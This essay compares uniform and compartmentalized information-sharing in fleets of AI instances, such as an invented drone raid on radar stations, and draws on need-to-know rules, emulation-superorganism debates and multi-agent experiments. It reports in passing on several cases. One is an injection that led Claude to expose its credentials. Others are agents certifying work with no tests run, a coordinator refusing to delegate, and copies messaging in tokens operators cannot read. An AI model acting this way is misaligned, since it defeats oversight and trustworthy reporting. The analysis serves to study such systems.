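# Compartmentalization versus uniformity in fleets of AI instances

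## What AI instances share, and what is lost when one is captured

A company or an army can run many copies of one AI model at once. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own inputs and memory, and many instances of one model that work for the same side make up a *fleet*. The operator can give every instance the same information, which is called *uniformity*, or divide the information so that each instance holds only a part, which is called *compartmentalization*.

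A uniform fleet is easy to coordinate because each instance can infer what information the others have and what they are likely to do. But an adversary who captures one instance then has everything the operator gave any of them. Dividing the information among instances limits that loss but also removes the common knowledge that made coordination easy. Armies and intelligence agencies have long divided their secrets among people, and this has caused delays and missed warnings.

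### Weights, context, memory and credentials

Two instances of one model can share some things and differ in others. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that anyone who copies an AI can choose to include the weights alone, the weights and the operator's standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Separating four things makes it easier to see what is lost when an instance is captured.

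The *weights* are the many billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and they are the same in every copy. Willison (2024), a software developer with a blog on AI, quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that every server loads the same file, which never changes once loaded. The weights carry what the model learned in training, such as languages, programming and general knowledge of tactics. They do not contain current orders unless the operator trained those orders in, in which case every copy would have them.

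The *context* is what one instance has been told or has observed since it started, including its orders and notes. For current language models it is mostly text. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how coding assistants handle long sessions, describes how a client program sends the model the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the full message history each time the assistant calls it. The model keeps nothing between calls. An operator can therefore keep a fact from an instance by leaving it out of that text, unless the instance can infer it or look it up.

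*Stored memory* consists of files outside the model that an instance can read later. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) put agents through 32 separate conversations, none of which carried over the dialogue of the one before. The agents still kept a continuous identity file because they reread it at the start of each session. This kind of persistence comes from the stored files, not the weights. Stored memory can also be much larger than an instance's current context. In the system that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, a separate store holds a complete log of each session, and the instance fetches the parts it needs. A captor will therefore care about everything the instance can access, not just what is in its context.

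*Credentials* are the keys, passwords and tokens that let an instance act on other systems. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a thief can take them without changing the underlying model. In an early design of one Anthropic product, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to plant text that persuaded Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new sessions and give them work. The engineers moved the tokens into a vault, and a separate program now uses them on Claude's behalf, so the instance never handles them.

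According to a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat each agent as a separate party with its own identity. Shared keys are another form of uniformity. Even if an operator has carefully divided a plan among its agents, one stolen key gives the thief access to everything the agents sharing it can reach.

Compartmentalization can limit the context, memory and credentials that each instance holds, but not the weights, because an instance that computes on its own hardware needs all of them. (A device that relays messages to a distant data center holds no weights, but it stops working when the link goes down.) An operator who learns of the theft can cancel a key and, with some difficulty, change a plan, but nobody can take back a copied weights file.

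### What a captor learns

*Capture* means that an adversary gains access to an instance and what it holds. The adversary may seize the machine, break in over a network, or take control through hostile text that the instance reads. A captor who can only read the instance's contents gets its orders, files and keys. A captor who can also run the copy can learn more generally how it behaves, by placing it in invented situations and watching what it does.

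*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence of how much a captured instance would reveal about the others, though it comes from questions about probabilities and decisions, not battlefield conditions. The study separates the model level, which the weights define, from the instance level, which is the model together with the text in its context. Because a model generates its reasoning partly at random, two instances with the same starting text can reason differently and reach different beliefs. Instances that shared a passage of reasoning gave more similar answers than instances that had each reasoned separately. Even so, evidence from one instance usually helped to predict another that had reasoned differently.

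So a captor learns how the instances tend to behave. Running the copy a thousand times might show that it usually turns back when it loses radio contact, but not where the other instances will go when they turn back, if that was only in their orders.

If another instance of the same model wrote the plan, the captor could ask the captured copy to plan the same operation and treat its answers as guesses at the real plan. This is an inference from the similarity between instances, and the guesses would be better if the captor already had more of the planner's information. It suggests that a secret is safer when it depends on facts the captor lacks than when it depends on a clever choice that the same model would make again.

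### Need-to-know and cells

The usual rule for dividing information is *need-to-know*: a person or an instance receives information only if its task requires it. Under the US government's version, given in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *need-to-know*, an official must determine that the recipient "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in an authorized government function. The recipient must also hold a security clearance. *Intelligence Information*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, explains that a clearance means a person has been judged loyal and trustworthy, but does not entitle them to secrets their job doesn't require. According to the same briefing, the rule is difficult because intelligence has value only if it reaches the people who can use it, but every additional reader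 raises the risk of a leak.

The parallel rule in computer security is "least privilege". The *Need To Know* page from Fraunhofer, the German research organization, treats it as the same idea as "need-to-know", though "need-to-know" is generally applied to people and "least privilege" to computer processes. AI instances fall somewhere between the two, because they are processes but receive briefings in plain language, as people do. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, describes one instance of Claude directing others as subagents and sending them instructions. Since the directing instance writes the others' orders, it would be the natural place to apply need-to-know, but it would also be the worst instance to lose.

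A *cell* is a small group whose members know one another but little about the rest of the organization. Underground movements organize into cells so that one arrest endangers only a handful of people. A fleet could do the same by giving the full facts of a job only to a small group of instances. Those instances would then have *shared context*, meaning information that each of them holds and can assume the others in the group hold.

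### Two sources of friction

Clausewitz, a Prussian officer of the Napoleonic period, used the word *friction* in *On War* for whatever separates real war from war on paper. He compared action in war to walking in water, where even the most natural movement becomes hard. An army consists of individuals, even though it looks like a single machine, and the least important of them can hold up a battalion. Bad weather also causes friction, as when fog keeps a report from reaching the general or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

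Some friction comes from the enemy, the terrain or bad luck. *Organizational friction* arises within one's own side, and the word was first used for this kind. Watts (1996), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces its earliest known use to a letter of September 1806, a few weeks before Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army. In it, the writer complained that the army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralyzing its ablest officer.

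Friction within an organization comes from human nature and from differences in what its members know. People tire, get scared, compete for credit and distrust one another. Differences in information cause other problems, as when two units guard the same road because neither has heard of the other's orders, or a commander waits for a report that is sitting on someone else's desk. If every member were tireless, brave and loyal, any remaining friction would come from these differences in information or from plain error.

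Neither Clausewitz nor Watts sorts friction in this way, but both provide material for doing so. In *On War*, the chapter *Concluding Remarks, Book 1* lists danger, physical effort, information and friction, then combines them into one "general friction". Watts expands the list to eight sources, listing imperfect information and resistance within one's own forces separately, although he also holds that all eight ultimately affect people's ability to think and act.

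The two kinds do mix. An 1812 essay, one of the early texts Watts lists, mentions troops who exaggerate their difficulties because they are uncertain of their situation, so missing facts add to their fear. Distrust is also mixed. Some of it is rivalry or temperament, but some is a sensible response to being unable to check who is speaking. A fleet would face that second sort as soon as captures became possible, because an adversary with a captured instance and its keys could pass for a friend. Anthropic already tells Claude to treat what its subagents send back as information, not commands.

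This division determines what we can learn about machines from the human record. If secretive agencies work badly mainly because their officials are rivals, copies of one model might keep secrets from one another without working much worse, but if the cause is that the facts are in different places, the copies have no obvious way to avoid the same problem. A drone does not need sleep, but language models may still share human traits such as rivalry, because they learn from human writing, and Anthropic expects that Claude "may be humanlike in many ways".

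### A hundred drones

In an invented example, a hundred drones have orders to disable ten radar stations along a coast at 5:40 in the morning. They fly in ten numbered groups of ten, one group to a station. All run the same model, and each runs it on its own onboard computer because the defenders will jam the radio. The plan has one line per drone, giving its route and target, and one fallback rule: if a station is still working at 5:50, the group with the next higher number attacks it.

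First, the operator gives every drone the whole plan. At 5:00 the defenders bring down drone 37 and read its memory. They now have all ten targets, all hundred routes, the hour and the fallback rule. If the fleet uses a common radio key, they can also send messages that the other drones will accept. The other ninety-nine drones are flying into an ambush, and the jamming, which the operator expected to be only a nuisance, may prevent anyone from warning them.

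Having the whole plan on every drone also makes the fleet good at its job. Suppose the defenders miss drone 37, and it runs into a storm instead. It can work out, without sending a message, that the rest of group four has the same storm ahead, that the group will be late, and that group five will take over its station. The drones of group five find the station still transmitting at 5:50 and reach the same conclusion from their own copies of the plan.

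Now the operator gives each drone only its own line of the plan, the hour, and a key that works for that drone alone. Defenders who capture and read drone 37 learn one station, one route and the hour. They can also guess that other drones are coming, since nobody sends a single drone against a radar station, and that attacks elsewhere will probably also start at 5:40. Dividing a plan does not protect a fact that every part has to include, such as the hour, so one captured line in a hundred reveals more than a hundredth of the secret. The other nine stations and ninety-nine routes still stay hidden.

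Drone 37 has also lost a lot. It cannot tell whether any other drone is heading for its station, or whether the aircraft crossing its path is on its own side. When the storm makes it late, it does not know whether another drone will fill the gap. If it arrives to find the station already burning, it does not know where else it could help. It can reason much as drone 41 would, since they run on the same weights, but it does not have drone 41's orders. These losses are informational, since a brave and loyal human pilot with the same one line of orders would be just as stuck.

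Dividing the drones into cells would fall in between. If each group of ten shared its own ten lines, one capture would expose one station and one group, and the members could cover for each other on the way in. Group five would still not know that it was supposed to finish group four's station. Under any of these arrangements, defenders who got drone 37's computer running could rehearse ambushes against it and see which way the model tends to turn. Their findings would apply, more or less, to the other ninety-nine drones.

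Views differ on whether, and how much, a fleet that divides its information takes on the organizational friction of human armies and agencies. One view is that identical copies coordinate well even when the operator keeps them apart, because each can predict how the others will reason. Another is that limiting what the copies know brings friction back. This view has roots in Watts's argument that technology will not rid war of friction and in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes 2020), which makes a similar case about AI. A third view is that good design can settle the tradeoff, using numerical models of what each capture would expose to help choose which instance holds which facts.

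## The view that identical copies coordinate well even when kept apart

The idea that copies of one mind would work together unusually well predates today's language models. The writers who developed it were mostly asking what would happen to companies and governments once software could do any human job. They argue that copies coordinate well in general, and mostly do not discuss what happens when an adversary captures one. The claim that copies would still coordinate well after an operator divides the information among them is an inference from their work.

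### Copies of a trusted mind

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a program, save its state at any moment, and delete it. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

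Trust in such a group would come from testing. An operator saves the state of one emulation, makes copies, and puts them through psychological tests and staged situations while inspecting the running software. Every copy starts with the same motives and loyalties, so the results also apply to untested copies, whereas an army that finds one recruit loyal learns very little about the next. Different experiences might later change the copies' values, so the members would consent to being deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the saved state. Shulman thinks this could produce an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", whose members could cooperate even without laws to hold them to their agreements.

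Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argues that in a large group of selfish people, each has a reason to let the others do the work, because one person's contribution barely changes the result. Designers might build minds without self-interest, particularly if many copies existed and losing one did not threaten their purpose. Those copies would need no system for punishing shirkers. But Sotala doubts that copying alone is enough, since emulated humans might cooperate no better than humans do now.

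The copies also need "non-indexical" goals, meaning goals that do not refer to whoever holds them, as Bostrom and Shulman (2023) specify in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. For example, a thousand copies with the goal of getting a radar station destroyed share one goal, whereas copies that each aim for their own survival have different goals.

The saved-state idea is easy to apply to neural networks. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a hypothetical AI that enforces a constitution. Its makers would keep copies of the weights in several places and reload the original as a check.

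### Reversion

Shulman's most useful case for a divided fleet concerns arms control. Two states that distrust each other agree to restrict a dangerous technology, and joint teams of copies from both sides inspect for violations. Each state fears that the other's inspectors will use what they see to plan an attack. Shulman proposes regularly reverting the inspectors to their saved states, which erases what they have learned. Their messages would be public and short enough to prevent hidden codes, but each inspector could independently alert the world to a violation. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector that has full access to private computers, reports whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the search.

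Reverting an instance to a saved state is a form of compartmentalization, though Shulman does not call it that. It limits how long an instance holds a fact, whereas need-to-know rules usually limit who may hold it. Suppose an AI inspector visits one site a day and reverts every night. An adversary who captures it on the thirtieth day gets one day's findings instead of thirty, along with whatever was in the saved state. Human organizations cannot make an officer forget a briefing, but the operator of a language model can remove what an instance has learned by starting a new session and wiping any stored memory.

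With reversion, an inspector forgets each day's work, so it cannot notice that today's shipment resembles last week's. Someone who reads all the reports could notice, but then the collected reports become what needs protecting.

### Firms run by copies

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes hypothetical companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. Patel is only 25% sure that the picture is roughly right. In the main example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. No manager works toward a private aim, and decisions across the company follow one vision.

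A much larger central copy, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialized copies and later absorbs what they have learned. Patel calls this merging and suggests it could work through written summaries, direct edits to the weights, or shared internal representations, which are the numbers a neural network passes between its layers. Copies that exchanged these representations directly would not have to turn their thoughts into words and back, and Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

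Sotala gives a more modest reason to expect fewer misunderstandings between copies, which is that they would have very similar concepts. People misunderstand one another partly because they associate the same word with somewhat different concepts. Two copies could perhaps settle in ten words what two strangers would need a page for, which would help a fleet that can send only brief messages.

Patel expects the copies to specialize in their skills but to share most facts, because storing facts takes few resources. In a footnote, Patel compares them to the cells of the body, each of which carries the whole genome but uses only a small part of it. If a copy can be captured, ease of storage no longer justifies giving every copy everything. The loss would be serious because, as Patel explains, when any firm can copy skilled workers, its remaining advantage is its data and models, which a rival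 can get only by theft. If the firm also shared everything among its copies, a thief could take it all by capturing any one of them.

### Deciding from the center

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge is local, such as knowing which trucks are traveling half-empty. He argued that the people on the spot should make the decisions because they cannot pass all of this knowledge on in time. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case by turning more local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting a headquarters consider much more of that data at once.

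Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each with an asset such as a café. The number λ measures how much more each extra unit of effort produces when headquarters directs the assets together. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that extra unit's value, before any gain from joint direction, that a manager could still produce without headquarters. Headquarters can process only K of the N assets. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

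λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can process all ten assets needs a λ of about 1.24, while one that can process only five needs about 2.49. Central control is therefore better in more cases as AI raises K, the number of assets headquarters can process.

Part of the case for local ownership in this model is that managers who own their cafés try harder to learn the neighborhood's tastes. Loyal copies would not need that incentive, so only the informational part of the case applies to a fleet, and AI weakens that part too.

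Central control also fits well with need-to-know. A headquarters with the whole plan can send each of a hundred drones its own orders, and no drone has to know about the others. This takes a hundred links. If every drone dealt directly with every other, it would take 9,900, using Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's count of n(n − 1) links for n units. As long as the links work, headquarters can move one group to cover for another without telling either group why.

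The arrangement depends on those links, and the economists would expect some control to stay local even if AI made every decision, because signals take time and connections fail. They mention drones in combat, which may have to respond within milliseconds, and rovers on Mars, which may have to wait up to 21 minutes for a reply from Earth. Jamming would in effect lower K. If headquarters cannot receive signals from any drone, K is zero and no value of λ is large enough.

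They also point out that headquarters' knowledge may become easy to send outward, which can make local control workable where it was not before. In a fleet, that would mean loading the whole plan onto every drone, so capturing one would again expose everything.

### From coordination to capture

None of these authors makes the full argument that a fleet could divide its information and still coordinate well, but their work provides most of the steps.

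Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributes most coordination costs in companies to differences in values. People hide information to get a better deal, and their employers pay for monitoring and audits. Dai argues that almost all of these costs would disappear if all the workers were AIs loyal to the chief executive. By the same reasoning, instances in a fleet would withhold only what the operator told them to, and none would hold back a report to protect its own standing.

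Loyalty also removes the danger of betrayal, which is one reason for secrecy. A reader commenting under Dai's post quotes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where he writes that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. An operator who does not fear informants can tell each instance more. But loyalty does little against capture, because defenders who pull the memory out of a downed drone do not need its cooperation.

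Copies can also be briefed quickly. Shulman suggests letting an emulation learn what a job requires, saving its state, and using copies of that state for the separate parts of the work. An operator could keep several saved states, each briefed for a different job, and start a replacement as soon as an instance was lost. The operator could also withhold the details of a task until shortly before it began. If the hundred drones received their targets only at the edge of the jammed area, nobody could recover a target from a drone that came down earlier.

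The ability to replace instances would also make losing them less serious. Shulman imagines a war in which the winner loses 90% of its population. This would be a disaster for individuals who care about their own survival, but for a superorganism that can rebuild, it is no worse than the deletion and replacement that happen every day. The danger to such a fleet would be the theft of its information, since a new copy cannot make a stolen plan secret again.

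The last step is for copies to predict one another's behavior. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a population of identically motivated copies would provide a lot of data for predicting how each copy behaves. If tests show that the model turns back whenever its partner is shot down, a drone that sees one of a pair fall can expect the other to turn back without receiving a message from it. This works only for behavior that depends on what both drones can see.

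Bostrom and Shulman come closest to discussing capture when they warn that an attacker could perfect an attack on one copy and then use it on the entire "copy clan". They also warn that a state whose wealth consists largely of the intellectual property in digital minds might lose it in a single theft.

Together, the steps make a reasonable case that a divided fleet would work better than a divided human agency. Its members would follow secrecy rules without office politics, and the operator could replace and rebrief them quickly. It is harder to show that such a fleet would work nearly as well as one that shares everything.

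### When copies may not talk freely

Patel's "approximately no miscommunication" refers to messages between copies, and compartmentalization stops many of those messages from being sent. Drones 37 and 41 might understand each other perfectly, but that does not help if the operator has forbidden drone 41 to reveal its route. Richard Ngo's argument in *AGIs as collectives* also depends on contact, since he expects copies that generate new knowledge to be more efficient when they can share it.

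Rohin Shah, summarizing Dai's post for a newsletter, raised the related objection that loyal AIs would still have different information. He wrote that the trouble with working in large companies had been that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand easily, not that aims conflicted. Dai replied that copies with the same values "can just ask each other to honestly tell them whatever information they need", and that the technical difficulty of spreading information seemed a much smaller problem than conflicting values. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that coordination could be poor even among agents whose values match perfectly.

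Dai's answer is persuasive for a company with a secure network, but it fails in a fleet whose members may be captured. If every instance honestly answers any copy that asks, a captor can use one captured copy to collect the whole plan. To prevent this, instances would have to check who was asking and refuse questions that went beyond the asker's task, and they would sometimes refuse a loyal copy with a good reason to ask. Instances cannot tell from shared values whether another copy is still under friendly control, so they would still need the checks that shared values were supposed to make unnecessary.

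Merging would make the information harder to contain. An operator can read a written message and delete a route from it before sending it. A block of numbers from inside a network might carry facts nobody meant to send, and a filter would have more trouble finding them. In another footnote, Patel allows that firms might keep communication in discrete tokens, the word-like units that language models read and write, because a narrow channel forces the sender to pick out what matters. But the tokens need not belong to any human language, so an operator might not be able to read them either.

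Shulman's inspectors manage with short public messages and no memory of earlier inspections because their job is fixed in advance. They look for violations, and any one can raise the alarm alone. Drones that each photographed a separate stretch of coast could probably work under similar limits. The radar raid is harder because when a storm delays group four, another group has to find out that a station is still transmitting.

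## The view that limiting what copies know brings friction back

The objection that gave Dai pause comes from Robin Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias. Shulman had imagined teams of loyal copies, and Hanson answered that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", because many other things also affect how well people act together. He did not list them, but what each instance knows is an obvious candidate in a fleet whose operator divides information among the instances.

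Hanson pointed out that a brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and a firm more unified values than a nation, so shared values seem harder to achieve at larger scales. This evidence is weaker for exact copies, because neither evolution nor any firm has been able to duplicate a mind. His other points still apply to copies.

Hanson expected the parts of a large system to diverge as they adapted to different local conditions. As he read Shulman, a mind's values were like a small file that could stay the same in every part while everything else changed. Hanson doubted that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind, and thought that finding and correcting the differences might be expensive. Using only short-lived copies of one original would prevent drift but reduce innovation, because the emulation with the best average across all tasks may be much worse at each task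 than a specialist. But specialists may have no easy way to merge into one mind that keeps everything they have learned.

Language models have only part of this problem. If their weights stay fixed while they work, two instances come to differ only through their contexts and stored notes, and an operator can merge notes more easily than brains. But merging the notes also recombines the secrets the operator had separated.

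Hanson granted that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would "coordinate a bit better", but he saw no reason to expect much more coordination at larger scales.

### Facts that nobody can gather in time

Watts argued that critical information is scattered across time as well as space, so nobody can collect all of it before having to act. He was responding to some American officers who, in the mid-1990s, expected new sensors and networks to let commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield".

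The argument borrows from Hayek, who observed that people discover much of what they know only while making plans and carrying them out, so they cannot pass it on beforehand. Other facts cannot be shared because they do not exist yet. After the 1991 Gulf War, American officers disputed whether the coalition had destroyed enough of Iraq's Republican Guard to stop it from threatening neighboring countries. Watts argues that the answer depended on what Iraq did next, so Western observers could not be sure until October 1994, when units with surviving tanks moved to threaten Kuwait again.

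Watts also appealed to tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, pilots who train together learn how the others react to surprises, which no database contains. This part of the argument is weaker for copies because they start out with the same habits, although they do not know one another's circumstances.

Watts eventually traced friction to three sources: the limits of human minds and bodies, the scattering of information, and the way combat can magnify small differences. He thought human limits alone would make friction persist. A fleet of drones would not have those limits, though language models have limits of their own. Information would still be scattered, because a drone is in one place at a time and cannot see the storm over another group's route.

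Combat between machines could also magnify small differences. Watts describes a study from the RAND Corporation in which James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa simulated a land battle between Blue and Red. They calculated losses with two equations, where B(n) and R(n) are the numbers of troops at step n:

B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048

R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512

In the simulation, each side called for reinforcements when its own losses, or the ratio between the forces, crossed a set threshold. The simulated troops could not tire or panic. When Blue began with 500 troops, Red could win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed back and forth between those two numbers. These reversals generally disappeared when the researchers scheduled the reinforcements in advance. The researchers warned against assuming that real battles work the same way. But the reversals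 came from decisions that depended on the state of the battle, and machines would have to make such decisions too.

Watts concedes that technology might bring together more of the explicit information scattered over a battlefield. In a trial that began in September 1993, a US squadron flew twenty F-15 fighters with a data link that showed each pilot where friendly and enemy aircraft were. The pilots reported drastically better awareness, and Watts suggests that such an advantage can improve a side's ratio of kills to losses four- or fivefold. An operator who keeps each drone from knowing where the others are gives up some of that advantage. The fleet might still win, because Watts argues that what matters is how much friction one side suffers compared with the other.

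### AI agents organized like a company

Jeremy McEntire, an engineering manager who writes about why organizations fail, wanted to know whether the same failures would appear without humans. His paper *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026) reports experiments on AI agents organized like people in a company. He describes the main experiment in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*. Four setups received the same job of building the server side of an application out of seven services. Each had the same unnamed AI model and a $50 budget, and McEntire graded the results on a rubric he had registered in advance.

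| Setup | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 28 of 28 | It did the whole job alone |
| A coordinator with workers | 64% | The coordinator refused to delegate |
| Eight agents coordinating through shared work products | 32% | The services had incompatible interfaces at every boundary |
| A pipeline of specialists with reviews between stages | 0 | The agents planned and wrote no code |

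CIO's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn't work* (2026) treats the 28 as separate attempts, and Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News' *Agentic AI Swarms Degrade Decision-Making* treats them as programming tasks. But McEntire describes a single task in the interview, so 28 is probably the number of points on the rubric. In that case, 64% is the grade for one piece of work, not a success rate, and a second run of the same setup might have earned quite a different grade.

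The pipeline had six safeguards against the failures McEntire expected. It still went through five stages of planning without producing any code. This cost $1.90 according to the interview, or the full $50 according to McEntire's article *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace*. Other pipeline runs failed in ways familiar from office work. Reviewers rejected code four times, raising 69 objections but identifying no verifiable error. Two rulings made 28 seconds apart conflicted, one rejecting a component and the other approving it. Nine test stages certified the work without running a test.

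McEntire concludes that the causes are structural, because the agents had no careers, egos or office politics. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, offers some support. It sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems almost perfectly into problems that organization theorists already knew about, although categories that broad might fit almost any failure.

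McEntire's results give mixed evidence on whether dividing information within a fleet saves effort. When every agent talked to every other, coordination overhead rose from 25.5% with three agents to 69.4% with fifteen, as the number of pairs rose from 3 to 105. Splitting a hundred drones into ten sealed groups of ten would cut the number of pairs by a factor of eleven, so by this measure compartmentalization would save effort.

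It would also make lost information harder to recover. Suppose one agent turns a specification X into a summary Y, and a second agent, who sees only Y, writes instructions Z for a third. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y carries about X. The third agent cannot recover what the first summary left out. McEntire estimates that the hierarchy lost about 74% of the specification's intent over six stages, which is what would happen if each stage dropped about a fifth of what it received. He estimates that the single agent kept 86%. The inequality limits the third agent only if it has no other access to the original specification. A company can let its workers look at the original, but a need-to-know rule may forbid it.

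McEntire's experiments do not show that structure alone caused the failures. In his article he also blames training, because the models learned from the output of organizations that talk about work instead of doing it, so different training might help. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) criticizes designers who give agents human job titles and little memory, then make them communicate through written prompts. A human developer might notice that a new feature contradicts an earlier decision, but an agent without the history cannot. Better memory would help an ordinary company, but not a fleet whose operator withholds the history on purpose.

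Copies with the same goals should at least avoid the distortion that comes from conflicting interests. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) draws on the economists Crawford and Sobel, who showed that messages become less precise as the interests of sender and receiver diverge, until they carry no information at all. If the interests match perfectly, the sender can reveal everything. However, an operator can create conflicting aims by giving copies different jobs. For example, reviewers raised objections because McEntire's scoring system rewarded them for doing so.

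*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing need-to-know. In its experiments, a manager agent split up a job and gave each sub-agent a narrow part, and constraints that the manager had not written down tended to disappear. When building a news recommender, single agents mostly combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards (30 of 50 runs), while teams mostly relied on a language model without them (37 of 50). The manager had left information out but was not trying to keep it secret. As the title indicates, the teams were also more effective.

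### The argument in premises

Hanson, Watts and McEntire were not writing about fleets that divide information in case of capture. Combining their points gives this argument:

1. Instances that must adjust to one another as events unfold need shared facts about the plan and the situation.
2. Compartmentalization takes some of those facts away from some instances.
3. Identical weights do not supply the missing facts.
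4. Therefore, a compartmentalized fleet will coordinate worse than a uniform one at such tasks, even if every instance is loyal and capable.

The first premise leaves out jobs that instances can do separately or on a fixed schedule. It also leaves open how much worse coordination will be, which controlled tests of agents with partial information can help measure.

Someone who favors need-to-know might dispute the second premise, because the rule is supposed to withhold only what a task does not require. In other experiments, McEntire found that adding information to an agent's context either did nothing or interfered with its work. But the operator has to decide what each instance needs before the task begins, and group five's drones have no use for group four's target until a storm delays group four. Hayek made this point when he argued that people discover what they need to know while they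 act. The manager agent that forgot to mention the safeguards had a similar problem.

The third premise is hard to dispute for facts that arise after training. Two copies may draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, but neither can deduce a route the operator picked at random. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) similarly argues that in groups of agents, extra reasoning "is wasted when every reasoner continues to receive the same unusable state".

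Even if all three premises are true, there may be little friction if machines can exchange facts faster than the situation changes, because an instance could get a fact when it needed it instead of holding it in advance. A storm may take minutes to delay group four, but a radio message takes a fraction of a second, so group five could hear about the delay long before 5:50. The messages might also be short. In one of McEntire's experiments, 15 well-chosen tokens of text gave the receiving agent 98.8% of the achievable benefit, and copying another agent's internal state into the receiver added almost nothing. If that holds more generally, a fleet could coordinate over a low-bandwidth channel without the direct exchange of representations that Patel imagines.

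But a need-to-know rule limits what instances may share, however fast they can communicate. If the rule bars group five from learning group four's target, a faster radio does not help. The operator could let instances release facts when circumstances change, but then someone has to judge whether the asker needs them, and that takes knowledge of the wider plan. If only headquarters has that knowledge, jamming can cut the drones off from it, and if an instance in the field has it, the enemy can capture that instance.

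AI instances would still shorten the delays that secrecy causes, because they could decide in seconds on a request that a human official might take days to approve. A divided fleet with working links could therefore be much quicker than a divided agency. But an instance can only request information it knows exists, so a drone in group five that has not been told about group four's station will not request its coordinates.

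## The view that the tradeoff can be settled by good design

An operator can choose an arrangement between giving every instance the whole plan and giving each one only its own orders. It can decide which instances should hold each fact, estimate what a capture would expose, and look for the arrangement with the best balance. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem to understand terrorist and criminal networks, and computer scientists now study it to stop groups of AI agents from leaking private data. None of the work described here concerns fleets that might lose instances to capture, so applying it to them is an inference.

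### Scoring secrecy and communication

A covert organization has to stay hidden while its members coordinate. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, looked for the pattern of contacts that best balances secrecy and communication. They treat the organization as a network that links any two members who communicate directly, and they give each network one score for communication and one for secrecy. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out the formulas.

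The communication score of a network with n members is

I = n(n − 1) / T,

where T adds up the number of links on the shortest route from each member to every other. If everyone talks to everyone directly, I is 1. Longer routes lower it.

The secrecy score S is the share of the organization that stays hidden, on average, after an opponent finds one member. In the simplest version, the opponent is equally likely to find any member and then discovers each of that member's contacts with probability p. Finding a member with d contacts leaves a hidden share of

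u = (n − 1 − p·d) / n,

and S is the average of u over all members. The best network has the highest product of I and S, so it cannot make up for a zero on one with a high score on the other.

The table gives the scores for ten members when the opponent discovers every contact of the member it finds (p = 1). The last two columns use a version in which well-connected members are easier to find.

| Network | I | S, all equally easy to find | I × S | S, central members easier to find | I × S |
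|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (one center, nine outer members) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Ring | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Ring with five links between opposite members | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Complete (everyone linked to everyone) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The star does well because its outer members have only one contact each. An opponent who finds one of them also finds the center, but the other eight stay hidden. Messages still travel quickly, since any two outer members are two links apart. In a ring, a message to the opposite side crosses five links.

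The complete network does better when contacts are hard to trace. With ten members who are equally likely to be found, the star's product is 0.5 − 0.1p and the complete network's is 0.9 − 0.9p, so the complete network's is higher whenever p is below one half. Lindelauf and colleagues also found that either the star or the complete network is best, depending on p. But p measures only whether an opponent can trace members. Each drone in a uniform fleet carries the whole plan, so a captor can read everyone's orders without tracing any contacts.

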